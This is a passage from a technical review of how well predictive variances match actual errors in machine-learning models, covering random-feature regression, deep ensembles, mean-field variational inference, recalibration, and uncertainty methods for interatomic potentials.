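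The class must have finitely many components, because the space of a typical Gaussian process kernel contains functions that are tiny in the training region and huge outside it, which makes the worst ratio infinite. Wei and colleagues therefore compute the bound for polynomials and for a finite set of random waves, which they use as a stand-in for the Gaussian process. The bound is guaranteed only if the prediction error belongs to the class. To ensure this, they rely on the class containing the target exactly, and of the five targets, only the magnet's free energy met that condition.

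## Random-feature models with more parameters than data

A random-feature model is a two-layer neural network whose first layer keeps its random initial values. For an input x with d coordinates, it predicts

f(x) = Σ aⱼ max(0, θⱼᵀx/√d),

where the N vectors θⱼ are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the N weights aⱼ. The usual training method is ridge regression, which minimises the sum of squared residuals plus a penalty proportional to λ Σ aⱼ². With a Gaussian prior on the weights and Gaussian noise, the ridge fit is also the posterior mean, and λ sets the ratio of the noise variance to the prior variance. This is another linear-Gaussian model, but N can be much larger than the number of observations n, so the model can fit even noisy data exactly.

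### Double descent

As a model gains parameters, its test error often falls, rises to a peak where the number of parameters equals the number of observations, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. *Bayesian Double Descent* (Polson and Sokolov, 2025) illustrates it with polynomials fitted to 20 noisy observations of sin(5x). Degree 5 predicts best. Around degree 20, the curve passes through every observation but oscillates wildly between them. At degree 50, many curves fit the data exactly, and the fitting method returns the one with the smallest coefficients, which predicts better than the degree-20 curve.

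*The generalization error of random features regression* (Mei and Montanari, 2019) derives the error when the input dimension d, the sample size n and the number of features N all grow in fixed proportion. As the ridge penalty λ goes to zero, the error becomes infinite at N = n, then decreases as N grows further. Choosing the best λ for each N removes the peak.

### Comparing the variance with the error

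Baek, Berchuck and Mukherjee (2023), in *Asymptotics of Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation in Random Features Regression*, ask whether the predictive variance follows this error. They compare two averages over test inputs. One is the squared distance between the posterior mean and the target function. The other is the predictive variance, which includes the model's estimate of the noise variance. They set that estimate by maximising the marginal likelihood, which gives

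σ̂² = yᵀ(y − ŷ)/n,

where ŷ lists the fitted values. This is the training error, with the ridge penalty included. Since λ fixes the ratio of the noise variance to the prior variance, σ̂² also sets the scale of the prior.

The target is a constant plus a linear function of x with mean square A and a random nonlinear function with mean square B. The noise has variance s². The target need not lie in the model class, and when n and N are only proportional to d, the model cannot learn the nonlinear part at all. That part adds B to the error and otherwise acts as noise, like the omitted components of a Gaussian process. In this limit the average predictive variance is

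A(1 − L) + B + s²,

where L lies between 0 and 1 and depends on N/d, n/d, λ and the activation function. In very wide models, L is the share of the linear part that the prediction recovers.

In their first simulations, Baek and colleagues used 100 input dimensions, 300 observations and a noiseless linear target with A = 1. Twenty simulated values of the predictive variance were close to those given by the formula. For the same setting, the table lists the formula values of the predictive variance and the true squared error as λ goes to zero.

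| Features | Squared error | Predictive variance | Error-to-variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 2.0 |
| 270 | 1.63 | 0.16 | 10 |
| 330 | 1.48 | 0.145 | 10 |
| 600 | 0.17 | 0.145 | 1.2 |
| 900 | 0.10 | 0.145 | 0.69 |
| 3,000 | 0.044 | 0.145 | 0.30 |
| Unlimited | 0.028 | 0.145 | 0.19 |

The model is overconfident on both sides of the peak and becomes underconfident beyond about 670 features.

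With fewer features than observations, the ratio of true squared error to predictive variance is n/(n − N). The noise estimate σ̂² is too small because it divides by n, while fitting N weights leaves only n − N residuals free to vary. Dividing by n − N would restore the match. Without that correction, error and variance agree only when observations far outnumber features, and keeping the gap below 10% requires about eleven observations per feature. Baek and colleagues consider the sample sizes needed for agreement unreasonable for many learning problems.

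Even this agreement comes entirely from σ̂², which includes the remaining error, as the noise estimate did for the straight line fitted to a parabola.

### Why the variance has no peak

Two factors in the predictive variance cancel near N = n, but the true error has no such cancellation. As N approaches n from below, σ̂² shrinks in proportion to n − N, while the spread of the plausible functions relative to σ̂² grows as 1/(n − N). Above n, the data leave N − n directions in weight space undetermined, which would make the variance grow with N − n. But the fitted prior scale shrinks as 1/(N − n), because the weights needed to fit the data are very large just above n and shrink at that rate.

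This result depends on letting d go to infinity before λ goes to zero. At any finite size with N = n, a very small λ makes the computed variance numerically unstable, as the simulations show.

A follow-up paper, *Robust Predictive Uncertainty and Double Descent in Contaminated Bayesian Random Features* (Caprio, Papagiannouli and colleagues, 2026), could give the opposite impression. Caprio and colleagues allow a fraction of the prior and of the noise distribution to be arbitrarily wrong, and derive bounds on the resulting predictive variance. They prove that the bounds peak at the same model width as the ordinary predictive variance, but they only assume that the ordinary variance has a peak. In their simulations, the peak is in the sampling variance over new data and new random features. When they added large outliers to the outputs, the error peak became higher but stayed at the same model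 width.

### Wide models and easy targets

Wide models are underconfident because of the functions their prior makes likely. In a very wide model with the activation function above, the linear part of a prior draw has 2.75 times the variance of the nonlinear part, whatever the prior scale. Since the data cannot determine the nonlinear part, the model treats it as noise. So even with λ = 0, the model in effect assumes a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.75, where the signal is the linear part and the noise includes everything the model cannot learn.

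Increasing λ adds explicit noise and lowers the assumed ratio. The modeller can therefore match any true ratio A/(B + s²) below 2.75, but none above it, because that would require a negative noise variance. Mei and Montanari found this threshold when studying the best λ for prediction, which is positive below the threshold and zero above it. Baek and colleagues show that below the threshold, the predictive variance minus the true noise variance equals the squared error at the best λ, while above it the variance is too large.

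Noise variances of 5 and 0.2 illustrate the two cases. For a linear target with A = 1, these give signal-to-noise ratios of 0.2 and 5. The table shows the limits for very wide models with three observations per input dimension.

| Noise variance | Regularization | Squared error | Predictive variance minus true noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (best) | 0.028 | 0.145 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | None (best) | 0.092 | 0.145 | 0.64 |
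| 5 | Best | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1 |
| 5 | None | 1.64 | 0.145 | 11 |

Width alone does not make a model underconfident, since the last row shows that the same unregularized model is overconfident when the data are much noisier than it assumes. With the best λ, Baek and colleagues find a ratio below 1 over a wide range of finite widths for the low-noise target. For the high-noise target, they find a possibly better match, but the result is less clear-cut.

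In the noiseless case, most of the excess comes from the fitted prior scale, which implies a nonlinear part with variance 0.104 although the target has none. The remaining 0.041 of the 0.145 predictive variance is uncertainty about the linear part, which is not far from the actual error of 0.028.

The scale is too large because, for an unregularized wide model, σ̂² is the maximum-likelihood scale of an interpolating Gaussian process. Predictions from small datasets inflate that scale, as they did with the kernel that was too rough. The leave-one-out estimate would remove the average mismatch here.

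Baek and colleagues also drew 10,000 values each of the predictive variance and the squared error, with a noise variance of 0.2. Both distributions looked Gaussian, but they barely overlapped near N = n. The researchers conjecture, but do not prove, that both quantities have Gaussian fluctuations in general, as in Freedman's sequence model. They expect the posterior's coverage to be arbitrarily low or high, depending on how the dimensions grow.

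### How the variance depends on regularization

Baek and colleagues prove that the limiting predictive variance never decreases as λ increases. If the noise variance were fixed, the predictive variance would fall, because a larger λ narrows the prior and shrinks the posterior variance. But a larger λ also worsens the fit to the training data, which raises σ̂² by more than enough to offset this. For the noiseless target and a very wide model, the predictive variance is 0.145 at λ = 0 and rises to 1, the full variance of the target, as λ goes to infinity.

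### Three objections

Baek and colleagues use the predictive variance, which includes the noise estimate σ̂², although someone interested in the target function might prefer the posterior variance, which leaves it out. They argue that switching would make little difference in over-parameterized models, where the training error is close to zero, and would worsen the mismatch in models with fewer features than observations. With 150 features, for example, σ̂² is half of the predictive variance, so leaving it out would double the ratio of squared error to variance from 2 to 4.

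The reply is right about the size of the change, but noisy data make the posterior variance of a wide model hard to interpret. An interpolating model estimates the noise as zero and attributes all scatter to the function. With a true noise variance of 0.2, its posterior variance is 0.345, nearly four times the squared error of 0.092. Even for the high-noise target at the best λ, where the table's ratio is 1, the posterior variance (1.02) exceeds the squared error (0.65) because the model treats some of the noise as a nonlinear part of the function.

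The λ that gives the best predictions may not give the best variance. Baek and colleagues respond that narrower intervals would require an even smaller λ than the one that predicts best, which they find an odd consequence of over-parameterization. In the very wide models above the threshold, λ cannot be made smaller because the best λ is already zero.

They concede that random features are not a realistic model of Bayesian deep learning, where the first layer is also trained. But they argue that the quality of the variance matters in its own right, because practitioners use random features to approximate kernel methods.

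### Cold posteriors

Bayesian neural networks often predict better with a cold posterior, which is sharper than the usual one. A cold posterior is the usual posterior raised to the power 1/T and normalized, where the temperature T is below 1. In a linear-Gaussian model, this multiplies the posterior variance by T and leaves the mean unchanged. SafeBayes does the opposite, widening the posterior by giving the likelihood less weight.

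Baek and colleagues conjecture that cooling may help because posteriors are too wide in highly over-parameterized models with little noise. For the noiseless target above, a temperature of T = 0.19 would make the predictive variance equal the squared error. Cooling cannot improve the posterior mean of a random-feature model, but Baek and colleagues suggest that in more complicated models a wide posterior averages over too many weights that predict badly.

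Later work supports the idea that cooling can correct an excessive variance, but finds another possible cause of the excess. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, study a common approximation that treats the weights as independent under the posterior. They prove that in linear regression with a correct prior and noise variance, this approximation gives the correct mean, but its average variance on inputs distributed like the training data is either correct or too large.

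Suppose a model has two weights, each with prior variance 1, the noise variance is 1, and all 100 observations are at the input (1, 1). The data then determine the sum of the weights but not their difference. At (1, 1), the exact posterior variance is 0.010 and the approximate one is 0.020. At (1, −1), the exact variance stays at its prior value of 2, but the approximate one is again 0.020. A temperature of one half therefore corrects the approximate variance at inputs like the training data but makes it worse elsewhere. Consistent with this, Odgers and colleagues find that a "warm" posterior, with a temperature above 1, works better on inputs unlike the training data.

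*Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) tested several approximations to the posterior on three image-classification datasets, with four priors and temperatures from 1 down to one ten-millionth. The choice of prior hardly mattered, but the benefit of lowering the temperature depended strongly on the approximation and was large for the one that treats weights as independent. This is evidence that approximation error is a cause of the benefit. But the priors were all simple distributions over individual weights, with fixed settings, so the experiment does not rule out another cause, a prior that puts too much probability on complicated functions, as in the random-feature model. The experiment also scored class predictions rather than comparing squared errors with a predictive variance.

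Approximating the posterior cannot be the only cause of the cold posterior effect, because *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) finds it in linear regression with exact posteriors. The paper attributes the effect to the posterior underfitting the data. It also gives an example where a wrong noise model leads to overfitting, so a warm posterior predicts better. The posterior of a random-feature model can also need either narrowing or widening. For example, the unregularized model with noise variance 5 has a predictive variance of 5.14 but an average squared error of 6.64 on new observations, so its posterior needs widening.

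### Other results on over-parameterized models

Several related results measure different errors. Polson and Sokolov, for example, study the error of the estimate and do not compare it with a posterior variance. They argue that double descent is compatible with the marginal likelihood's penalty on more complex models, because a large model's error depends on the prior on its parameters.

Wakayama and Imaizumi (2023), in *Bayesian Analysis for Over-parameterized Linear Model via Effective Spectra*, consider linear regression with far more weights than observations and a target inside the model class. They use half of the data to find the directions in which the inputs vary most, and concentrate the prior there. They then bound how fast the posterior converges to the true function, measured by squared prediction error. This bound limits both the error and the spread of most of the posterior,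 but does not show that they are equal.

*Uncertainty Quantification of Next Generation Reservoir Computing* (Popa, Basu and Wells, 2026) provides the closest comparison. It studies time-series forecasting by ridge regression on past values and their products. Its theory for many features assumes a correct model class and a known noise variance, and it measures squared error on new observations. When the weights are random with equal variances, the predictive variance is too large if the true weights are smaller than the prior implies, and too small if they are larger. The same rule holds for a single weight and for any number of features per observation. It changes in the random-feature model because the estimated noise scale, σ̂², adjusts the prior to the size of the target, so only the prior's proportions remain wrong.

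In *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) measured the gap between predicted and true class probabilities for classification with random features. When they chose the regularization to give the best predictions, the gap followed a curve resembling double descent as the number of features grew. Choosing it by marginal likelihood and averaging over the posterior gave well-calibrated probabilities but more classification errors.

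## Deep ensembles and Bayesian neural networks

In a random-feature model the first layer stays fixed, so the posterior has an exact formula. When training adjusts every layer there is no such formula, and the variance has to come from a collection of networks. A deep ensemble is a handful of networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Each member outputs a mean and a noise variance for every input. The ensemble predicts the average of the means, and its predictive variance is

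(average of the members' noise variances) + (variance of the members' means).

The first term estimates the noise. The second measures how much the members disagree and takes the place of the posterior variance.

An approximate Bayesian network gives the same sum, with sampled sets of weights instead of separately trained members. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units at each prediction. Variational inference fits a simple distribution to the posterior, and the Laplace approximation puts a Gaussian around the best weights. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples from the posterior itself but takes much more computation.

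### Bias in a model that contains the target

A large enough network can approximate any continuous function, so its approximation error is close to zero. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that the network can still be badly biased, because a finite dataset may not show the target's shape and training nearly always includes regularization, such as a penalty on large weights or early stopping.

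Regularization makes the variance misleading because it lowers the variance while raising the bias. For one polynomial coefficient w, shrunk by a factor L, the sampling variance is L²s²/n and the squared bias is (1 − L)²w². With w = 1 and s²/n = 0.1, lowering L from 0.9 to 0.5 cuts the sampling variance from 0.081 to 0.025 but raises the expected squared error from 0.091 to 0.275. An exact Bayesian posterior would at least include the prior's allowance for bias, but the disagreement within an ensemble does not include any, because a bias that all members share does not make them disagree.

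### A curve that is hard on the left

Jiménez and colleagues tested this on the curve

f*(x) = sin(1/[5(x + 0.16)³]), with x between 0 and 1 and noise variance x⁴.

The curve completes seven oscillations between 0 and 0.2, with almost no noise. Beyond 0.4 it only declines gently, while the noise's standard deviation grows to 1. About 7% of the inputs fall below 0.2, so a dataset of 100 observations has roughly one point per oscillation there.

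An ensemble of ten networks, each with four hidden layers of 100 units, produced predictions that missed the curve on the left. The networks largely agreed there, so the reported model uncertainty was low even though the predictions were systematically wrong. The noise estimate was also far too high in that region. With 500 observations, it improved on the right but stayed too high on the left.

Jiménez and colleagues conclude that more data do not correct the problem. Their evidence is weak, since even 500 observations give only about five points per oscillation, and the average bias did fall, from 0.147 with 100 observations to 0.100 with 500. A network can represent this curve closely, so the mismatch should eventually shrink with more data, unlike the mismatch between a straight line and a parabola.

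### Why the learned noise includes the error

The inflated noise estimate follows from the training loss. Each member minimises the average of

(y − f̂(x))²/(2u(x)) + ½ log u(x),

where f̂ is its mean and u its noise variance. Hold f̂ fixed and average over new outputs at one input x. The loss is then lowest when

u(x) = E[(y − f̂(x))²] = s²(x) + (f*(x) − f̂(x))²,

which is the true noise variance plus the squared error of the mean. The main text of Jiménez and colleagues adds another s² to the middle expression, which counts the noise twice, but their appendix has the correct formula.

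If every member draws a flat line at zero through the oscillations, the squared error there averages about 0.5. The learned noise variance is then also about 0.5, although the true noise variance is below 0.002. The straight-line model's noise estimate also absorbed misfit, but it had to be the same at every input. A network's noise estimate can vary with the misfit across inputs, so its total predictive variance may be about right for new observations everywhere. The split between noise and model uncertainty is still wrong, and an experimenter who used model uncertainty to decide where to measure next would avoid the left side, where more data would help most.

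Training on one output per input cannot separate noise variance from the variance of the true means. Foglia and colleagues prove that a calibrated network's variance is the average noise variance plus the variance of the true means, taken over all the inputs that the network cannot tell apart. To separate the two, they need two independent measurements at each input. These measurements share the same true mean but have independent noise, so any correlation that a calibrated model predicts between them must come from inputs it cannot tell apart. The predicted covariance equals the variance of the true means, which is about 0.5 for the flat line. They train the network to predict the second output from the original input and the first output. If the dataset has only one output per input and the modeller enters it twice, the covariance equals the total variance and does not separate the two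 parts.

The learned noise can also be far too small. The formula for u averages over new outputs, but the network learns u from the same outputs it uses to fit its mean. Once the mean passes exactly through a training point, the loss falls without limit as u shrinks towards zero there. In *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression*, Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025) prove that the unregularized loss has no finite minimum, and that penalising only the mean or only the variance does not help. In their experiments, strongly regularizing the mean made the prediction flat and attributed all variation to noise, while weakly regularizing it let the mean nearly interpolate the data. The transition between the two was sharp, with a comparatively narrow stable range, and repeated runs differed substantially.

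### What the spread of an ensemble measures

A trained network depends on its training data and on a random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. By the law of total variance, the variance of its prediction is the sum of a seed part and a data part. The seed part is the variance across seeds for a given dataset, averaged over datasets, and the data part is the variance across datasets of the seed-averaged prediction. The members of a deep ensemble share one dataset, so their spread estimates only the seed part. If the model were a straight line fitted by least squares, every seed would give the same line, so the ensemble variance would be zero for any dataset.

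Jiménez and colleagues measured how much of the predictive variance came from the training data and how much from the random seeds. Their networks predicted the logarithm of trip duration for 1.2 million New York taxi trips. They divided the data into 100 separate subsets and trained five networks on each. The variance of the predictions averaged 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from the seeds. An ensemble trained on 1% of the data had a variance of 0.0083, close to the amount due to seeds.

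Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, find the same division in classification but draw a more favourable conclusion. They estimate model uncertainty by retraining on reweighted versions of the data, and split this uncertainty into a part from the reweighting and a part from the random seeds. Deep ensembles capture the seed part, which is larger, and they take this as the reason ensembles work well. They also prove that the full estimate converges to the Bayesian one, but the proof does not account for bias because it assumes that the model contains the truth and that its best parameters are identifiable.

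In both studies, the benchmark is the variability of a single retrained network. The ensemble's own prediction is an average over M members, which divides the seed variance by M:

expected squared error = squared bias + data variance + (seed variance)/M.

The ensemble's predictive variance therefore omits the first two terms and includes the third without dividing it by M. With the taxi figures and ten members, an unbiased ensemble would have an expected squared error of 0.0033 + 0.0010 = 0.0043, about half the reported variance of 0.0083. A typical bias of about 6% of the trip's duration would make the expected squared error equal the reported variance, and a larger bias would make the ensemble overconfident.

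The taxi data give only weak support to the claim about inflated noise. The ensemble trained on 1% of the data estimated an average noise variance of 0.1222, compared with 0.1218 for networks trained on all of it. The difference was larger where the predictions were worse. But the full-data estimate is also a learned noise variance, so it includes any misfit that remains after training on all the data.

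Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating reported model uncertainty as a lower bound, but their results contradict this for some methods. The table's reference row gives the variance of a single network retrained on new data with new seeds. Each squared bias is the square of an average bias, so the average squared bias is at least that large.

| Method | Reported model variance, curve with 100 observations | Squared bias, same curve | Reported model variance, taxi trips |
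|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.022 | 0.0083 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.0106 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.016 | 0.0055 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.2 | 0.018 | 0.0137 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.1 | 0.032 | 0.115 |
| Reference | 0.041 | 0.007 | 0.0129 |

The ensemble's bias alone is at least three times its reported variance. The Laplace approximation and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo give variances of 4.2 and 2.1, respectively, for a curve that stays between −1 and 1. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo should come closest to the exact posterior, but this run had only 200 steps, so its variance may reflect the sampling more than the posterior.

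### The effect of treating weights as independent

Isolating the effect of an approximation requires a model whose exact posterior is known. In the linear regressions that Odgers and colleagues study, mean-field variational inference, which treats the weights as independent, gives the same mean predictions as the exact posterior, so only its variance can be wrong. If Σ is the exact posterior covariance of the weights, the approximation gives weight j the variance 1/(Σ⁻¹)ⱼⱼ. This is the variance the weight would have if all the others were known, so it never exceeds the weight's exact posterior variance. But in the exact posterior, the errors of different weights often cancel in a prediction. The approximation ignores this, so its predictive variance can still be too large.

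The approximate posterior variance can be further from the exact one than in the previous section's two-weight example. Suppose a model has P weights, each with prior variance 1, and the noise variance is 1. All 100 observations are at one input u, a unit vector with equal entries. The exact posterior variance at u is 1/101 for any P, while the approximate variance is 1/(1 + 100/P).

| Weights | Exact variance at u | Approximate variance at u | Exact variance at right angles to u | Approximate variance at right angles to u |
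|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0099 | 0.020 | 1 | 0.020 |
| 16 | 0.0099 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 1,024 | 0.0099 | 0.91 | 1 | 0.91 |

With 1,024 weights, the approximate variance at u is 92 times the expected squared error, almost as large as if the model had seen no data. Odgers and colleagues prove that as the number of weights grows, the approximate variance in this setting returns to its prior value at every input. They also prove that the ratio of approximate to exact variance averages exactly 1 over the principal directions of the posterior. Here the ratio is 92 in one direction and 0.91 in each of the other 1,023, so small underestimates in many directions offset a large overestimate in the one that matters for inputs like the training data. For inputs equally likely to point in any direction, the approximate variance is too small on average.

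The same pattern appeared when a smooth curve was fitted with 16 and then 1,024 basis functions. The exact posterior hardly changed, but the approximate variance became much too large. Of two neural networks trained on a noisy sine wave, the one with layers 512 units wide had much wider intervals than the one with layers 16 units wide, although both fitted the data reasonably well. This suggests a similar problem, but nobody knows the exact posterior of either network, so we can't tell how much of the extra width is error.

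### Measured errors and variances

*Position* compares reported variances mostly with other variances. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) compares them directly with squared errors on new observations, for a single network that predicts the sale prices of buildings. The dataset is difficult, with 372 buildings and 107 features. The squared error divided by the predicted variance averaged 11.3 after 500 training steps and 3.5 after 2,000. The variance stayed near 0.82, so the ratio improved only because the predictions did. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* reprints the experiment.

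The mismatches were much smaller in a model from image rendering, and went in both directions. *DP-Splat* (Dong, 2026) represents a three-dimensional scene as a mixture of coloured Gaussian blobs and predicts the colour at each location, with a variance. The model is an approximate Bayesian mixture, not a neural network, but it also uses a mean-field posterior. On synthetic data that matched the model, the average variance was within 2% of the average squared error. It was 18% too large on a held-out view of a Lego bulldozer and 21% too small on one of a chair.

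Across eight scenes, intervals that should have contained 68% of the true colour values contained between 59% and 81%. They were too narrow for three scenes and too wide for the other five. Raising the setting that controls the number of blobs made the intervals' coverage more accurate in four scenes and less accurate in the other four. Each figure comes from one held-out view, so the exact values are uncertain, but no single correction factor would suit all the scenes.

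### Recalibration on held-out data

The usual correction keeps the predictions and adjusts the variances to fit errors on held-out data. In the building-price experiment, this meant replacing each variance v with wv + b, where w and b were fitted to the observed errors. The average ratio of squared error to variance fell from 11.3 to 0.82 early in training and from 3.5 to 0.79 at the end, so the corrected network was slightly underconfident on average.

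The individual ratios at the end still had a standard deviation of 2.6, compared with the roughly 1.1 expected if the corrected variances had been right up to a constant factor and the errors Gaussian. Some buildings therefore still had errors far larger than their variances implied, and a correction with only two fitted parameters could not fix this.

*Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) considers rescaling necessary for networks that learn a mean and a variance together. Before rescaling, four such methods had average negative log-likelihoods between 12 and 104 on UTKFace, a set of face photographs, but below 4 on two tabular datasets. The paper suggests that the tabular values were lower because training stopped before the mean could interpolate the outputs and the variance could collapse.

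Recalibration against noisy outputs corrects the total predictive variance but doesn't fix a wrong split between noise and model uncertainty. It also assumes that the held-out inputs resemble those the model will receive in use. In the example with 1,024 weights, dividing every variance by 92 makes the variance at u correct. At right angles to u, the variance should be 1 but drops from 0.91 to 0.0099, so a good approximation becomes overconfident by a factor of about 100.

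If the new inputs cover the same range as the held-out ones but in different proportions, one can refit the factor after weighting the held-out errors to match the new proportions. If the new inputs lie outside that range, the factor has to come from new measurements there.

### Predicting the error with a second model

*DEUP* (Lahlou et al., 2021) estimates the error more directly. It trains a second model to predict, from the input, the main model's errors on held-out data. For squared error, the second model estimates s²(x) + (f*(x) − m(x))². Subtracting an estimate of the noise variance leaves an estimate of the squared error against the target. This estimate includes both bias and variance, whereas the spread across networks does not include bias. If a network fits a flat line through the oscillating curve, its held-out squared errors on the left average about 0.5, and the second model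 can learn that value even when all the ensemble members agree.

The subtraction is difficult because a noise variance learned by the main network already contains the squared error, so subtracting it leaves roughly zero. The noise estimate has to come from another source, such as repeated measurements or a known instrument error. If the noise is about the same at every input, users of *DEUP* who only need to rank inputs can skip the subtraction.

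The second model also needs a lot of data, because a single squared Gaussian error has a standard deviation 1.4 times its mean. The model therefore has to average over many similar inputs. Rivera's local correction for Gaussian processes relies on the same kind of averaging.

*Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks* (2025) freezes a trained predictor and fits a separate variance network with the same loss as before. Because the mean is frozen, it cannot shift to mask the misfit, and the predicted variance tends to the noise variance plus the squared error of the mean. The variance network takes both the input and the prediction, so an unusual prediction can raise the variance. The method's guarantee covers only regions represented in the variance network's training data.

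A change in how often different inputs occur harms the second model less than it harms a single correction factor, because the second model estimates the error separately for each input. New kinds of input are a problem for both. For example, a second model trained only on the right side of the oscillating curve has no examples of the large errors on the left. Giving it the prediction as an additional input helps only if the prediction looks unusual, and a flat line through the oscillations may not look unusual.

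Detecting that an input is unfamiliar is a different task from estimating the error on it. Paplhám and colleagues ranked methods by detection and by regret for networks trained on one label per image. On seven image-classification datasets, the agreement between the two rankings was between −0.30 and 0.26, where 1 means identical rankings. A user who expects new kinds of input therefore needs at least some measured outputs for them, whichever repair they choose.

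## Interatomic potentials fitted to near-exact data

An interatomic potential is a formula for the energy of a group of atoms, given their positions. Its gradient gives the forces on the atoms, so a computer can use it to simulate how a metal melts, cracks or responds to radiation. Physicists can calculate the same energies from quantum mechanics, usually with density functional theory (DFT), but the computing time limits them to small groups of atoms. They therefore run thousands of small DFT calculations and fit a faster potential to the results.

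Repeating a well-converged DFT calculation gives almost the same answer, so the data contain hardly any noise. Swinburne and Perez (2024), in *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime*, point out that the potential must also take little compute to evaluate, so no single choice of its parameters matches all the calculations, and that the data far outnumber the parameters. One of their examples, a potential for tungsten, has 1,596 parameters and up to 129,853 training values.

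In these conditions almost all of the error is misfit, and the posterior variance is close to zero. For example, suppose a constant c is fitted to x² on [−1, 1] using a thousand observations with a noise standard deviation of 0.01. The posterior concentrates around 1/3 with a variance of 10⁻⁷. The mean squared error stays at 4/45, or about 0.089, which is the same floor as for the straight line and about 890,000 times the variance.

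Errors in this section are measured against DFT, which is itself an approximation. DFT forces depend on which of many approximate formulas the physicist chooses for one term of the energy (Simmons, Swinburne and colleagues, 2026, *Physics Informed Priors for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials with Uncertainty Quantification*).

### Scoring one setting at a time

The posterior narrows because of the loss that Bayesian inference minimises. Let q be any distribution over the parameters θ. One can score q by the log loss of its averaged prediction,

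G(q) = −E[log ∫ p(y | x, θ) q(θ) dθ],

or by the average log loss of single parameter settings,

L(q) = −∫ E[log p(y | x, θ)] q(θ) dθ.

The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality G(q) is never larger than L(q). The Bayesian posterior minimises the training-data version of L plus a penalty for departing from the prior, and this penalty shrinks as 1/n. Since L is an average over settings, it is lowest when q puts all its weight on the best setting. With enough data the posterior concentrates there, even if a wider distribution would predict better.

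For the constant, G and L rank two weightings of c in opposite order. If all the weight is on c = 1/3, both scores are about 441. If the weight is spread evenly between 0 and 1, G is close to zero because the averaged prediction has a density close to 1 at nearly every output. But L rises to about 996, because most single values of c are far from most outputs. Bayesian inference therefore concentrates the weight at c = 1/3.

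### A bound that rewards spread

Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, replaces L with a tighter bound on G:

G(q) ≤ L(q) − V(q), where V(q) = E[ Var_q(p(y | x, θ)) / (2 max_θ p(y | x, θ)²) ].

V measures how much the plausible settings disagree about the probability of an output. Subtracting it rewards a spread-out posterior. Masegosa proves that the distribution minimising the new bound predicts at least as well as the best single setting, measured by log loss. A version computed from training data adds a penalty for departing from the prior, as in Bayesian inference.

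SafeBayes makes the posterior concentrate on the best single model to keep the squared error low. Masegosa wants a good predictive distribution instead, and sees this concentration as the cause of poor predictions. In an example with a linear model whose assumed noise is too low, Masegosa's new posterior spreads over a wider range of intercepts to make up for the missing noise.

When the data are near-exact, the reward V is too small to make the spread match the misfit. The density divided by its maximum lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 1/4 and V is at most 1/8. Spreading the constant c around 1/3 with variance τ² raises L by τ²/(2σ²), where σ is the noise standard deviation. The spread that minimises the bound is therefore at most σ/2, or 0.005, whereas the typical misfit is 0.3. Swinburne and Perez also tried an ensemble method based on this bound and found it numerically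 unstable at low noise.

### One exact fit for every data point

Swinburne and Perez start from the behavior of G as the noise σ goes to zero. If no plausible setting reproduces the output at some training point, the log loss there grows as 1/σ². To avoid this, the posterior must give some weight, for each training point, to settings that are exact at that point. They call the set of all such settings the pointwise optimal parameter set (POPS) of the point. This set contains a single value when a constant is fitted to x², and every line through the point when a straight line is fitted. When the model is misspecified, no setting belongs to all the sets, so a posterior that gives weight to every set must keep a nonzero width however much data there is.

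From each set they take the member with the lowest loss on the data as a whole. For a model that is linear in its parameters, with features F(x), this is

θ_i = θ̂ + [rᵢ / h(xᵢ)] A F(xᵢ), with h(x) = F(x)ᵀ A F(x),

where θ̂ is the least-squares solution, rᵢ is its residual at point i, and A is the inverse of the average of FFᵀ. The leverage h measures how unusual an input is. The formula adjusts the least-squares solution just enough to remove one residual.

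These fits are used to build two posteriors. The ensemble version keeps all n fits, so its storage grows with the data. The hypercube version finds the principal directions of the fits, encloses the fits in the smallest box aligned with those directions, and samples uniformly inside it. Finding the directions takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters. After that, the computation per sample does not depend on n. The whole fit takes about twice as long as ordinary Bayesian ridge regression.

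For the constant model, the values that fit each point exactly are the values of x². Their mean is 1/3 and their variance is 4/45, which equals the average squared misfit. But a constant gives the same variance at every input. The table compares this with a straight line fitted to the same curve, for noiseless data and large n. The best line is also the constant 1/3, so the misfit is the same. Spread means the average squared distance from the least-squares prediction.

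| Input | Squared misfit | Spread of exact fits, constant | Spread of exact fits, line | Spread of box, line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.089 | 0.032 | 0.028 |
| ±0.58 | 0 | 0.089 | 0.046 | 0.056 |
| ±1 | 0.444 | 0.089 | 0.075 | 0.111 |
| Average | 0.089 | 0.089 | 0.046 | 0.056 |

The spread of the exact fits equals the squared misfit for the constant, but not for the line. In general, the spread averaged over inputs is the average of r²/h, where the leverage h averages to the number of parameters. If all points have the same leverage, the spread is the average squared misfit divided by the number of parameters. This helps explain why Swinburne and Perez found that the ensemble underestimates the size of the errors, even after they reweighted it.

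The box is wider because it depends on the most extreme fits. For the line, it contains the whole parabola, but its spread is too small by a factor of 1.6. For the constant, it runs from 0 to 1 and its spread is 0.111, which is 25% too large. Requiring the posterior to reach every set determines where it must have some weight, but not what its variance should be, so whether the variance matches the squared error has to be tested experimentally.

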